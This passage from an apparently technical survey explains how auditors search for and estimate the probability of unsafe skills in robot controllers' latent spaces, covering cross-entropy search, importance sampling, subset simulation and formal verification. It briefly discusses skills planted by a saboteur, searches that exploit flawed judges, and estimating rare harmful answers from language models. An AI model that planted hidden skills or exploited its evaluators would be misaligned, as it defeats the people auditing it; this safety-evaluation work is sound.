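All the tasks were useful ones, so applying these results to dangerous skills is an inference. Many dangers may be easier to find. A fall, for example, doesn't require precise hand placement, so direct latent search may well be enough to find falls. Gripping a person's arm or pulling a heavy object off a shelf is more like the shutter task, so a failed direct search is much weaker evidence that such a skill is absent.

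The search also had advantages that an attacker or a careless controller might not have. It could read exact contact forces, save the simulator's state and simulate 1,024 possible futures before each decision. People spent up to five hours per task defining the sequence of intermediate results and watching rollouts to correct it. An auditor looking for an unknown danger can't write such a sequence in advance.

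Each success also used a sequence of latents, with a new one every 0.4 seconds, so it doesn't show that any single latent lifts the shutter. An audit that tests latents one at a time could correctly find no unsafe skill even though a sequence of them causes harm (discussed further in "Skills in use"). The controller lifted shutters and carried cubes without having trained on objects, so an audit in an empty simulated room would also miss much of what it can do.

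### Finding more than one danger

Once a search finds one failure, it tends to keep finding the same kind. If a fall by the G1 gets a high severity score, most searches will end in a fall, and a skill that makes the robot punch may never appear. The auditor can repair or exclude the known failure and search again, or reduce the score of any rollout that resembles an earlier one.

The archive described under "Coverage" does this more systematically, because a fall and a punch land in different cells and don't compete. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, ran this kind of search in the 50-dimensional latent spaces of behavioral foundation models. The models controlled simulated walkers, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm moving a cube. Each search ran 200,000 rollouts and stored the best latent for each of 2,500 combinations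 of two measurements. It created new candidates by adding noise to stored latents or mixing two of them, then rescaling the results to the sphere.

By keeping varied behaviors, the archive search also reached higher maximum scores than a related optimizer that pursued only the score. Bendib and colleagues attribute this to the archive search avoiding local optima. Local optima could also trap a search for the most severe unsafe skill, since small changes to a skill that makes the robot stumble may produce nothing worse, while a series of changes to an unremarkable crouch may.

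For forward-backward models, they also used the prompting formula to guide the search. The formula uses the rollouts so far to estimate the latent z* that best fits the score, and the search moves each stored latent 2% of the way toward z*. Moving them all the way would have filled the archive with copies of one behavior. With severity as the score, an auditor could use the same step to find gradually more dangerous versions of each kind of behavior.

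Their results also affect when to audit. The archive search was already close to its best performance after 40,000 training steps, while the models kept getting better at following prompts long afterwards. A half-trained controller that follows prompts poorly may therefore already contain much of its final range of behavior, including the dangerous part.

Bendib and colleagues searched for good performance rather than harm, and they chose the two measurements in advance. Dangerous and ordinary behaviors can share a cell in one archive, so an auditor could build several archives with different measurements, which might separate them.

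### Searches that exploit the simulator or the judge

A search tends to pick out latents that a learned judge overrates, sometimes by a large margin. Suppose that in the sixteen-dimensional example, the judge's errors vary as much as true severity does and are independent of it. The highest score among 1,000 random latents will be about 4.6, just above the danger threshold. On average, half of that score is error, so the latent's true severity is only about 2.3. Trying more latents would raise the highest score, but on average half of it would still be error.

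In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured a similar effect in learned world models, which predict the results of actions without running a simulator. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. CEM searched for a sequence of actions that the model predicted would succeed, and the researchers ran the best sequence in the simulator after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and had fallen to 39% after 30, even though the outcomes predicted by the model kept improving.

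The cause was a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search found sequences that succeeded only because of that error. After 30 rounds, the search no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round. Training the model further on corrected positions reduced this share to 5%.

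Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a task with a robot arm. Limiting a search to latents that the system accepts therefore doesn't reliably protect against a flawed model. Tian and colleagues also couldn't reliably identify the bad sequences from the model's own predictions. They had more success with a second network that estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states. Penalizing sequences that didn't match this estimate raised the final success rate from 39% to 76%.

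In an audit, this kind of error would cause false alarms, but it could also hide real dangers. The search might find a truly unsafe latent in round 11 and drop it by round 30 for one that is dangerous only according to the model. The auditor should therefore run the best latents from every round in a more accurate simulator, or have a different judge score them, instead of checking only the final winner. (Networks that predict failures from finished rollouts, which appear under "Estimating the probability of a rare unsafe skill", need the same check.)

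A full physics simulator also has errors. Randomizing the physics, as in the second set of shutter runs, makes it harder for a search to find failures that depend on one exact value of friction or mass. But an auditor shouldn't discard every failure that occurs under only one setting. A skill that makes the G1 fall only on a slippery floor is still dangerous, and the auditor should report it along with the friction at which the robot falls.

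Changing the simulator is a stronger test. Swaminathan and colleagues used their search to make the G1 climb onto a 75-centimeter table, then trained a new policy to follow that movement. The new policy succeeded in all 48 trials in a version of the simulator that the training had not used, so the movement didn't depend on a quirk of one simulator. However, the trials used the new policy instead of the original latents, and the researchers did not test the movement on a real robot.

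Written criteria can have gaps as well. During development, Swaminathan and colleagues watched rollouts and rewrote any definition that accepted an unintended solution. They advise checking the motion as well as the score, since a search can exploit a missing condition. In an audit, a robot that lies down gently might be wrongly labeled unsafe because its trunk touches the floor. Watching the top-scoring rollouts usually reveals such errors quickly.

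### Reporting the search and its budget

To interpret a null result, a reader needs to know the exact algorithm and its settings, the score, the limits on the latents, the starting states, and the number of rollouts and restarts. In the sixteen-dimensional example, one version of CEM finds an unsafe skill within about 2,000 rollouts and the other never finds one, so a report that only says "we searched and found nothing" could refer to either version. The highest severity found is also useful. If ten searches all stop at 3.0 against a threshold of 4.5, 3.0 may be a real ceiling, or all ten searches may have stalled in the same way. A search with a wider spread can help tell which.

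The report should count the computation used by failed searches. Swaminathan and colleagues do this with the *expected runtime*, which is the total computation used by all runs divided by the number of runs that succeed. Suppose ten searches each have a limit of 4,000 rollouts, and two find an unsafe skill, after 1,000 and 3,000 rollouts. The other eight reach the limit, so the expected runtime is 36,000/2, or 18,000 rollouts per success. If no search succeeds, the auditor can report only the total number of rollouts used.

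A search budget that is enough for one controller may be too small for another. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searched for slight changes to the shapes of objects that would make robot policies fail at grasping, inserting or moving them. The effort needed to cause a failure depended on the policy and the task. An auditor can test the budget by planting an unsafe skill and checking whether the search finds it, as described in "Testing whether an audit finds what is there".

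The share of unsafe rollouts in a search does not measure the unsafe-skill probability. In the CEM example, that share rose from practically zero in the first round to 14% in the third and 75% in the fourth. The latent space didn't change, and the true probability under the prior stayed at 3.4 in a million, so the third-round share overstates it by a factor of about 40,000. A stalled search can instead underestimate the probability, giving 0% no matter how many rollouts it uses. Similarly, the seven successes in ten on the shutter task are a success rate for the search and don't show how many of BFM-Zero's latents would help lift a shutter.

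## Estimating the probability of a rare unsafe skill

A developer deciding whether to retrain the G1's controller would treat one unsafe rollout per thousand skill calls very differently from one per billion. The developer therefore needs to estimate the unsafe-skill probability, written P to distinguish it from the prior p(z).

### Counting unsafe rollouts

The simplest estimate, *plain Monte Carlo*, is the share of random rollouts that turn out unsafe. Each rollout counts as 1 with probability P and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is P(1 − P). The average of n independent rollouts has a variance n times smaller. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error:

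√(P(1 − P)/n) / P = √((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

Here nP is the number of unsafe rollouts the auditor can expect. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 unsafe rollouts, however rare they are. In the sixteen-dimensional example, where P is 3.4 in a million, that means 29 million rollouts, or more than nine years of movement at ten seconds each. (If no rollout is unsafe, the auditor can report only an upper bound such as 3/n.)

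Brute force is still sometimes possible. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car that crosses an intersection while its sensor misjudges the position and speed of another vehicle. When the other vehicle started on the same road as the car, 707.2 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 in a million with a relative error of about 3%. These simulations and those for three cases where collisions were more common took three weeks in total on a dedicated computer cluster.

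If the simulator is fast enough, an auditor has little reason to use anything more complex than plain Monte Carlo, which works without any guess about where the dangerous skills are.

### Sampling where the danger is

*Importance sampling* draws latents from a different distribution q(z), the *proposal*, which produces unsafe latents more often than the prior does. To correct for this, the auditor gives each unsafe rollout a weight:

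w(z) = p(z) / q(z)

If the proposal draws some latent 1,000 times as often as the prior would, an unsafe rollout from that latent counts as 1/1,000 instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the unsafe rollouts, divided by the total number of rollouts. On average, it equals P because q(z) cancels:

∫ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · f(z) dz = ∫ p(z) f(z) dz = P

The proposal must be able to produce every unsafe latent that the prior can produce. Otherwise, the left-hand integral leaves out part of the unsafe set.

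Any proposal that meets this condition gives the right answer on average, but some need far fewer rollouts than others. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [ ∫ p(z)² f(z) / q(z) dz − P² ]

If each latent is either always safe or always unsafe, the best proposal is the prior restricted to the unsafe latents. Every weight then equals P, so a single rollout gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing the unsafe set and P, but it is a useful target. When the same latent can give both safe and unsafe rollouts, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the best q(z) is proportional to p(z)√f(z). The ratio q(z)/p(z) should therefore be ten times as large for a latent that always fails as for one that fails once in 100 rollouts. Without the square root, it would be 100 times as large.

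In the sixteen-dimensional example, a good proposal is the prior moved so that its center is the mildest unsafe skill, with all sixteen coordinates at 1.125. The weight then depends only on the severity:

w(z) = exp(10.125 − 4.5 · S(z))

About half of the rollouts are unsafe. An unsafe rollout right at the danger threshold has a weight of about 1/25,000, and more severe ones have smaller weights. The integral in the variance formula is 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, or 6.09 times P², so the relative error is √(5.09/n). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 510 rollouts, or 85 minutes of movement, instead of 29 million.

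The same 510 rollouts would be enough in the needle version, since the calculation uses only verdicts. Finding the mildest unsafe skill would be harder, because the auditor would first have to find an unsafe latent by chance, whereas in the original version a traversal of 17 rollouts gives the skill's direction.

An auditor could also use the final Gaussian from a cross-entropy search as the proposal, but it has to match the prior closely in the directions that don't affect the danger. If its spread is 10% too small in every such direction, each one multiplies the integral in the variance formula by about 1.03. The combined factor is about 1.6 over 16 directions and about 1,400 over 256, and the number of rollouts needed rises by a similar factor.

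### A region that the proposal misses

Now suppose that latents with S(z) below −4.5 are also dangerous, as when a robot can fall by leaning too far either forward or backward. P doubles to 6.8 in a million, but the shifted proposal reaches the new region only about once in 10¹⁹ rollouts. The estimate can still be right on average because such a rollout would have a weight of more than 10 trillion.

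In any real audit, the estimate will be about 3.4 in a million, half the true value. The auditor would normally calculate the error from the spread of the weighted results. Those results include nothing from the second region, so the auditor would report a relative error of about 10%. The estimator's true relative error with 510 rollouts is more than 100 million.

If the auditor knows about both regions, they can draw half of the latents around each of the two mildest unsafe skills, and 510 rollouts again give a 10% error. In a forward-backward model, every latent has an exact opposite, so running the opposite of each unsafe latent takes little compute and helps the auditor check whether they have missed an unsafe region there.

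A more general safeguard is to draw some latents from the prior. If a tenth of them come from it, no weight can exceed 10, and a larger sample can reduce the true error. This would not be enough for an audit of 510 rollouts, because only about 51 would come from the prior and they would almost certainly all be safe.

Collision data from Wang and colleagues show how a simple proposal distribution can miss failures. They used the cross-entropy method to fit a single Gaussian to the sensor errors that cause collisions. In the rarest of their four cases, it produced no collisions. In the other three, it scored between 0.24 and 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, for covering the variety of collisions that brute force had found. A diffusion model trained on progressively nearer misses scored between 0.43 and 0.90 in those three cases, and 21% of its samples in the rarest case led to collisions. Wang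 and colleagues attribute the difference to the Gaussian's shape, which cannot fit failures scattered over several separate regions.

Changing the definition of danger can also make a sampler miss part of the dangerous region. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small language model continues a children's story in a toxic way. Two methods with purpose-built proposal distributions came within 8% of the reference value for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5. Reusing the same samples with a cut-off of 3 gave estimates about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted.

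An auditor who adds a new danger, such as punching, halfway through an audit faces the same problem. Rescoring stored rollouts works well if they came from the prior, but rollouts from a proposal aimed at falls may contain hardly any punches, and reweighting cannot replace the missing ones.

### Climbing through thresholds

*Subset simulation*, also known as *multilevel splitting*, doesn't require the auditor to know where the danger is. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Take a rising series of thresholds c₁, c₂ and so on, ending at the danger threshold c. A rollout above one threshold is also above all the lower ones, so

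P(S > c) = P(S > c₁) · P(S > c₂ | S > c₁) · … · P(S > c | S > cₘ)

where cₘ is the last threshold before c. Each factor can be as large as a tenth, and 1,000 samples are plenty for estimating a probability of that size.

The auditor begins with 1,000 latents from the prior, runs them all and sets c₁ so that the 100 most severe rollouts lie above it. The next step needs 1,000 latents distributed like the prior but restricted to severities above c₁. The auditor already has 100 of these and uses each as the start of a chain that takes nine more steps. At every step, the auditor changes each coordinate zᵢ by a small random amount to zᵢ′, accepting the change with probability

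min(1, exp((zᵢ² − zᵢ′²)/2))

This keeps the coordinates in the proportions that the Gaussian prior would give them. The auditor then runs the new latent, and the chain moves there if its severity is above c₁. Otherwise the chain stays, and the old latent is counted again. Once there are 1,000 latents above c₁, the auditor sets c₂ the same way and continues until the next threshold would reach c.

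In the original version of the sixteen-dimensional example, the levels would typically look like this:

| Latents drawn with severity above | Next threshold | Share above it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (the prior) | 1.28 | 10% |
| 1.28 | 2.33 | 10% |
| 2.33 | 3.09 | 10% |
| 3.09 | 3.72 | 10% |
| 3.72 | 4.26 | 10% |
| 4.26 | 4.5 (danger) | 34% |

The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.34, or 3.4 in a million. The first level uses 1,000 rollouts and the other five use 900 new ones each, for a total of 5,500.

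The relative variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of the relative variances of its factors. Each 10% step contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, and the last step contributes about 0.002. The total is 0.047, which gives a relative error of about 22%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 6.3 million rollouts for the same error. Importance sampling with the shifted proposal would need about 110, but the auditor would have to know where to put the proposal.

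The 22% error is calculated as if the 1,000 latents in each level were independent, but neighboring steps of a chain are similar and so provide less information. If the correlation makes each chain-generated level equivalent to half as many independent samples, the error rises to about 29%. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the estimates measures the error more reliably than the formula does.

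Subset simulation's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as the unsafe skill becomes rarer. If P were ten times smaller, subset simulation would need one more level of 900 rollouts, while plain Monte Carlo would need ten times as many rollouts. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) notes that the relative variance grows with log(1/P) for multilevel splitting and with 1/P for plain Monte Carlo.

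Subset simulation can also account for the second unsafe region if severity rises toward both regions. The first 1,000 latents come from the prior, so about half of the 100 chains would start on each side. But Norden and colleagues caution that the number of samples and how freely the chains move limit which kinds of failure the method finds. If severity on the negative side stayed at zero until the danger began, all 100 chains would start on the positive side, and the estimate would again be half the true value.

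### When the score gives no warning

In the needle version, the first 1,000 scores will almost certainly all be zero, so no threshold separates the top tenth from the rest. If the program keeps all the tied latents, the chains just sample from the prior, and 5,500 rollouts have about a 2% chance of finding anything unsafe.

It would be worse if the program picked 100 of the tied latents arbitrarily and counted this as a 10% step. Every such level would cut the estimate by a factor of ten even though the latents had become no more dangerous. After six levels, the estimate would be one in a million, with no evidence that the unsafe skill is that rare. An auditor should therefore report the thresholds along with the estimate and treat a repeated threshold as a failed run.

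Several researchers have met this problem with events that are defined only as yes or no. It is why Uesato and colleagues chose not to compare their method with subset simulation or the cross-entropy method. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) consider using the probability that the event will eventually happen as the score. This score would be ideal for guiding a search, but calculating it at the start of a run means calculating P itself.

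### Learning from weaker versions

Failures during training are another source of guidance, because a controller fails more often early in training than at the end, but often in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues recorded these failures and used them to predict where the finished controller was likely to fail.

The experiments used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from many different starting poses and a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls of randomly generated tracks. Training each humanoid controller took fewer than 300,000 runs. The median trained controller fell about once in 110,000 runs. A random test with as many runs as the training would therefore have had about a 6% chance of producing no falls.

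The failure predictor is a neural network. Its inputs are the starting situation, how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the controller was using. Its output is the probability of failure. To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. For the car, they drew 1,000 tracks each time. The table gives median results over five controllers:

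| | Random testing | With failure predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, runs to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid, runs to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

On the humanoid, the search took six minutes instead of three days, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training was simpler, but it typically took about 10,000 runs to find a fall. For one controller it never found one, presumably because the controller had learned to handle those poses but not some others.

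Estimating the probability was much harder than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues drew starting situations at random, accepted each with probability √f, where f is the predicted risk, and ran only the accepted ones. They counted each failure as 1/√f, averaged over the runs, and multiplied the result by the mean of √f across many random situations. Computing that mean required no extra runs. To come within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, the car needed 750 runs instead of 11,000, and the humanoid needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

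A search for failures succeeds once the predictor is right about one situation, but an estimate of their probability also depends on the situations the predictor considers safe. Failures there are rarely sampled and carry a large weight, so if the predictor underrates a whole group of them, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk on the humanoid by having the predictor give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any it had seen. They also suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside, which at most doubles the computation.

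For a skill-conditioned policy, the predictor's inputs would include the latent. Developers usually save versions of a policy during training, so an auditor with access to them could use falls from the early versions to learn which latents to try on the final one. A false alarm from the predictor uses up a rollout but does not distort the estimate, because the auditor still runs the skill and judges the result.

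The approach depends on the early versions failing in the same ways as the final one, which is plausible for a fall or a collision at full speed. The approach would not help find a skill that a saboteur added in the last stage of training. Similarly, testing an early version that can't yet kick would not show which latents produce a dangerous kick in the final one.

### From Gaussian latents to prompts

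The closest published match to subset simulation on a skill latent space concerns language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. Its method, RareTrap, starts from a Gaussian latent with 200 coordinates and turns it into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). A small separate language model supplies a vector for each token in its vocabulary. RareTrap uses fixed random matrices to convert the latent into 40 points in the same space as those vectors, then replaces each point with the token whose vector is nearest.

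The rest of the method works as in the sixteen-dimensional example, with 1,000 samples per level and a tenth of them kept. Severity is the length of the response, and the danger threshold is usually 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set exceeded 20,000. The estimated probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens was 3.35 in 10,000, based on 3,700 responses. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about one response that long from the same number of samples.

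Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models. All 40 main estimates for these models needed at most four levels, and 16 needed only the first 200 responses because the behavior was so common. To check the method, they ran it five times in each of four settings and compared the results with plain Monte Carlo. The averages fell inside the 95% intervals in all four settings. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

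Ties occur when two prompts produce responses of equal length or when different latents produce the same prompt. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate and that their program does not correct for them. Ties caused trouble in one setting with a smaller latent space, where a threshold repeated from one level to the next for both kinds of behavior, and the paper gives no estimate for either. This is a milder form of the problem in the needle version.

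The estimates also depended heavily on how RareTrap generated the prompts. Using token vectors from a different language model changed some estimates by nearly two orders of magnitude. For example, one model exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts with one set of vectors and on 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

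### Cars and trucks

Norden and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. Their random vector described the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behavior of five other vehicles on a simulated highway. They based the severity score on the shortest time to collision during a ten-second run and counted anything under 0.1 seconds as a failure. They estimated about one failure in 10,000 runs, or one every 1,250 miles.

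The method had up to ten times less variance than plain Monte Carlo for the rarest events, but it did worse on events more common than about one in 1,000. An auditor who expects many unsafe skills should therefore start with ordinary random rollouts, as RareTrap does with its first 200.

Norden and colleagues then trained a *normalizing flow*, a network that can generate samples and calculate how likely each one is, on the failures they had found. They used it as a proposal for importance sampling. The estimate's variance was about 100 times lower than that of plain Monte Carlo with the same total number of runs. The failures formed four groups, combining glare or rain with small or large differences in speed. In the glare cases, the vision system's output correctly indicated uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not allow for this and accelerated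 into that car.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily someone could mistake a search result for a failure probability. The study tested commercial self-driving truck software in a simulated scenario where the truck and another vehicle end up in the same lane, with random errors in the truck's reading of the other vehicle's position. The software had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, while a simple driver model from academic research crashed in 40.1% of runs.

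Two guided methods found collisions. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second policy to choose the sensor errors, rewarding it for collisions and for keeping the errors likely. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method trains a diffusion model on the runs that come closest to a collision. It caused a collision in 3.1% of 300 runs.

Neither percentage is the probability that the truck will crash, which the 2,000 safe runs put below about 0.15% for this scenario and error model. The study does not calculate weights for the collisions it found, so it gives no estimate below that bound. The diffusion model found more varied collisions than the method with the higher collision rate, which relied on much less likely sensor errors and settled on a single pattern. Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as physically unavoidable given the truck's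 brakes, and the other five as failures of the planning software.

### Altered models and reallocated samples

A language model can give a harmful answer to a prompt that it usually refuses, because it chooses each word partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several models the same 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

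To estimate the probability of harmful answers with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues changed the model's internal activity to make those answers more likely. They sampled from this altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they mixed the two models' word probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through an answer.

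Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead. They train the altered model with a smooth signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, and constrain it when the importance weights become unstable. The method doesn't need any examples of the event, which helps when an event happens once in a hundred million runs. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, with training included. The tests used fairly small models and events whose true probability the researchers could establish independently.

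Liu and colleagues keep the original model but change how they divide computation among its answers. They pause a set of half-written answers, group similar ones, and make extra copies in small groups while thinning out crowded ones. The copies share the original's weight, so the total weight doesn't change. The estimate is right on average however the auditor forms the groups, but bad groups make it useless in practice. Random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs for an event with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best grouping, based first on the model's internal activity and later on the toxicity score, was about twice as efficient as plain Monte Carlo.

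The advantage of this approach is that its samples still come from the original model. When the researchers widened the definition of a toxic story, estimates from the same samples stayed within about 14% of the reference value, and mostly within 3%.

These three methods estimate a different quantity from RareTrap, because they fix the prompt and vary the answer. The equivalent for a robot is f(z), the chance that one skill goes wrong. An auditor could need this for a skill the controller uses all day. Altering the policy would be awkward, since the weight is a product over every random action in a rollout, and small differences multiply over 500 steps. Reallocating samples looks more practical. An auditor could run 1,000 simulated rollouts, pause them every second, copy the ones where the robot is leaning badly, and give each copy its own random pushes for the rest of the run. Without some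 randomness after the pause, every copy would behave identically.

### Applying the methods to skill latents

Skill latents are easier to work with than prompts in one respect, because the designers of the latent space have already chosen a prior, and the auditor can usually calculate its density exactly. Eshra and colleagues had to invent a distribution over prompts. For latents on a sphere, as in BFM-Zero, the auditor can run subset simulation on standard Gaussian vectors and rescale each one to the sphere's radius just before giving it to the policy. The estimate then applies to latents distributed uniformly over the sphere.

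The starting state, friction and random pushes also affect a rollout. If the auditor leaves them out of the vector, a chain may keep a harmless latent because of one unlucky push. The auditor can add these conditions as extra coordinates, as Norden and colleagues did, and let the chains change them along with the latent. Each point then has one definite severity, and P becomes an average over skills and conditions together.

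Sudden changes in severity are a bigger worry for robots than for the sixteen-dimensional example. They can make many steps of a chain drop below the threshold and fail. RareTrap adjusts its step size between levels, aiming for about 30% of steps to succeed. If the steps have to become tiny, the 1,000 latents in a level will be nearly identical to the 100 seeds, and the true error will be far above 22%.

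Errors by whatever judges the rollouts also affect these methods' estimates. Suppose again that a learned judge's errors vary as much as true severity and are independent of it. Subset simulation would then estimate the chance that the judge's score exceeds 4.5, which is about 730 in a million. That is more than 200 times the true value, and extra rollouts would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Rechecking the final level with a stricter judge would expose this error, but not dangers that the first judge missed.

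Even an accurate estimate of P may be irrelevant for a planted skill, because anyone who knows the right latent can supply it every time, however rarely the prior produces it.

If the auditor knows the distribution of latents the controller sends, they can reuse the same rollouts to estimate the controller's probability of selecting an unsafe skill, by replacing p(z) in the weight with that distribution. In the sixteen-dimensional example, suppose the controller's latents are centered one unit along the diagonal. The probability is then 233 in a million, nearly 70 times the figure for the prior. Reweighting the 510 rollouts from the shifted proposal gives this number with an error of about 9%. The calculation assumes that the controller picks latents without regard to what the robot is doing, which is true of few useful controllers.

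## Proving a property over a whole region of skills

Even a very accurate estimate of the unsafe-skill probability cannot rule out unsafe skills in a region of the latent space, but a proof can. The auditor gives a program a region of latents, and the program calculates limits on what the robot could do under any of them. If those limits stay clear of the danger threshold, every latent in the region is safe, including the ones nobody has run. The Lipschitz argument under "Coverage" also covers whole regions, but the auditor has to know in advance how fast severity can change. The methods in this section derive their limits from the network's weights and a set of equations for the physics, so the result holds only for that network and those equations.

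### One bound by hand

Suppose that a walking policy has a single latent coordinate z between −1 and 1, which sets the robot's speed in meters per second:

speed = max(0, 1 + z) + ½ · max(0, 1 − z)

Each max(0, ·) is a *ReLU*, a function common in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero. The robot walks for two seconds toward a staircase 4.6 meters away. The auditor wants to prove that no latent makes the robot reach the edge.

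*Interval arithmetic* replaces z with its whole range. If z lies between −1 and 1, then 1 + z and 1 − z both lie between 0 and 2. The speed is therefore at most 2 + ½ · 2 = 3, and the robot covers at most 6 meters. This settles nothing, because the bound may simply be too loose. The program splits the range in half, repeats the calculation on each half, and keeps splitting any part it can't decide:

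| Latents | max(0, 1 + z) | max(0, 1 − z) | Speed | Farthest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 6.0 m | Split |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 4.0 m | Safe |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 | 5.0 m | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.25 to 2 | 4.0 m | Safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 4.5 m | Safe |

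The three safe cells cover the whole range, so the auditor has proved that every latent is safe without running any rollouts. The true top speed is 2 meters per second. The bound of 3 was too high because it combined the largest value of one ReLU, which requires z = 1, with the largest value of the other, which requires z = −1.

*Linear bound propagation* avoids much of this by keeping each quantity as a straight-line function of z. Here the two terms are 1 + z and ½ − ½z, and their sum, 1.5 + 0.5z, is at most 2, so no splitting is needed. If the input y to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the program encloses the bend between straight lines. For example, when y is between −1 and 1, max(0, y) lies between 0 and (y + 1)/2. This loses some precision, which the program can recover by splitting the latents or by treating negative and positive y as separate cases. Researchers call the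 repeated splitting *branch and bound*.

In the sixteen-dimensional example, one interval calculation covers the box where every coordinate lies between −1.1 and 1.1. The coordinates add up to at most 17.6, so the severity is at most 4.4 and the whole box is safe. The calculation works equally well for the needle version, because the program uses the formula for severity instead of scores from samples. But the box contains only about 0.6% of draws from the prior, and the program would need many more cells to cover the rest.

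### Carrying the bounds through a rollout

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) defines *step-wise verification* as checking whether the policy picks an unsafe action in a given state, without considering what happens next. That may be enough for a limit on joint targets, but a fall develops over many steps. *Closed-loop verification* starts from a range of states and a cell of latents, bounds the actions, and uses the equations of motion to bound the next states. It repeats this for every step of the rollout. If the range of states ever overlaps the dangerous ones, the cell remains undecided and the program splits it.

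The computed range can grow even when the robot is becoming more stable. Suppose a controller removes half of the robot's lean x at every step, so that x′ = x − 0.5x. If the lean starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later. A program that bounds the lean and the correction separately gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the program's range is about ±58, while the true lean is within ±0.001.

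*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this problem by expressing later states in terms of the starting state, so that related quantities can still cancel. Its program can also split the range of states partway through a rollout. With the same number of splits, splitting partway gave final ranges 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons a cell can remain undecided. If the cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, the program should cut it along the border between them. If all its states are safe but the bounds are too wide to prove it, the program should cut along the dimension that most affects the controller's actions. Geng and colleagues use quick simulations to guess which reason applies.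 A wrong guess wastes time but can't make the proof invalid. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method left 8.18% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% when the program halved every dimension each time.

### An aircraft steered by generated images

The closest precedent for a proof over skill latents comes from aviation. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. Each image is shrunk to 128 pixels, and it is hard to define which combinations of pixels look like a runway, so the team trained a generator to produce the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent coordinates. The latents were meant to capture other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Joining the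 generator to the controller gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

The proof divided position and heading into 128 bins each, which makes 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angle over all the states in the cell and all the allowed latents. The equations of motion then gave a range of next states, and every cell overlapping that range counted as reachable. The proof then worked backward from the cells outside the runway and flagged every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

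Unflagged cells are proved safe, but flagged cells may be safe or unsafe. The proof guarantees that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds.

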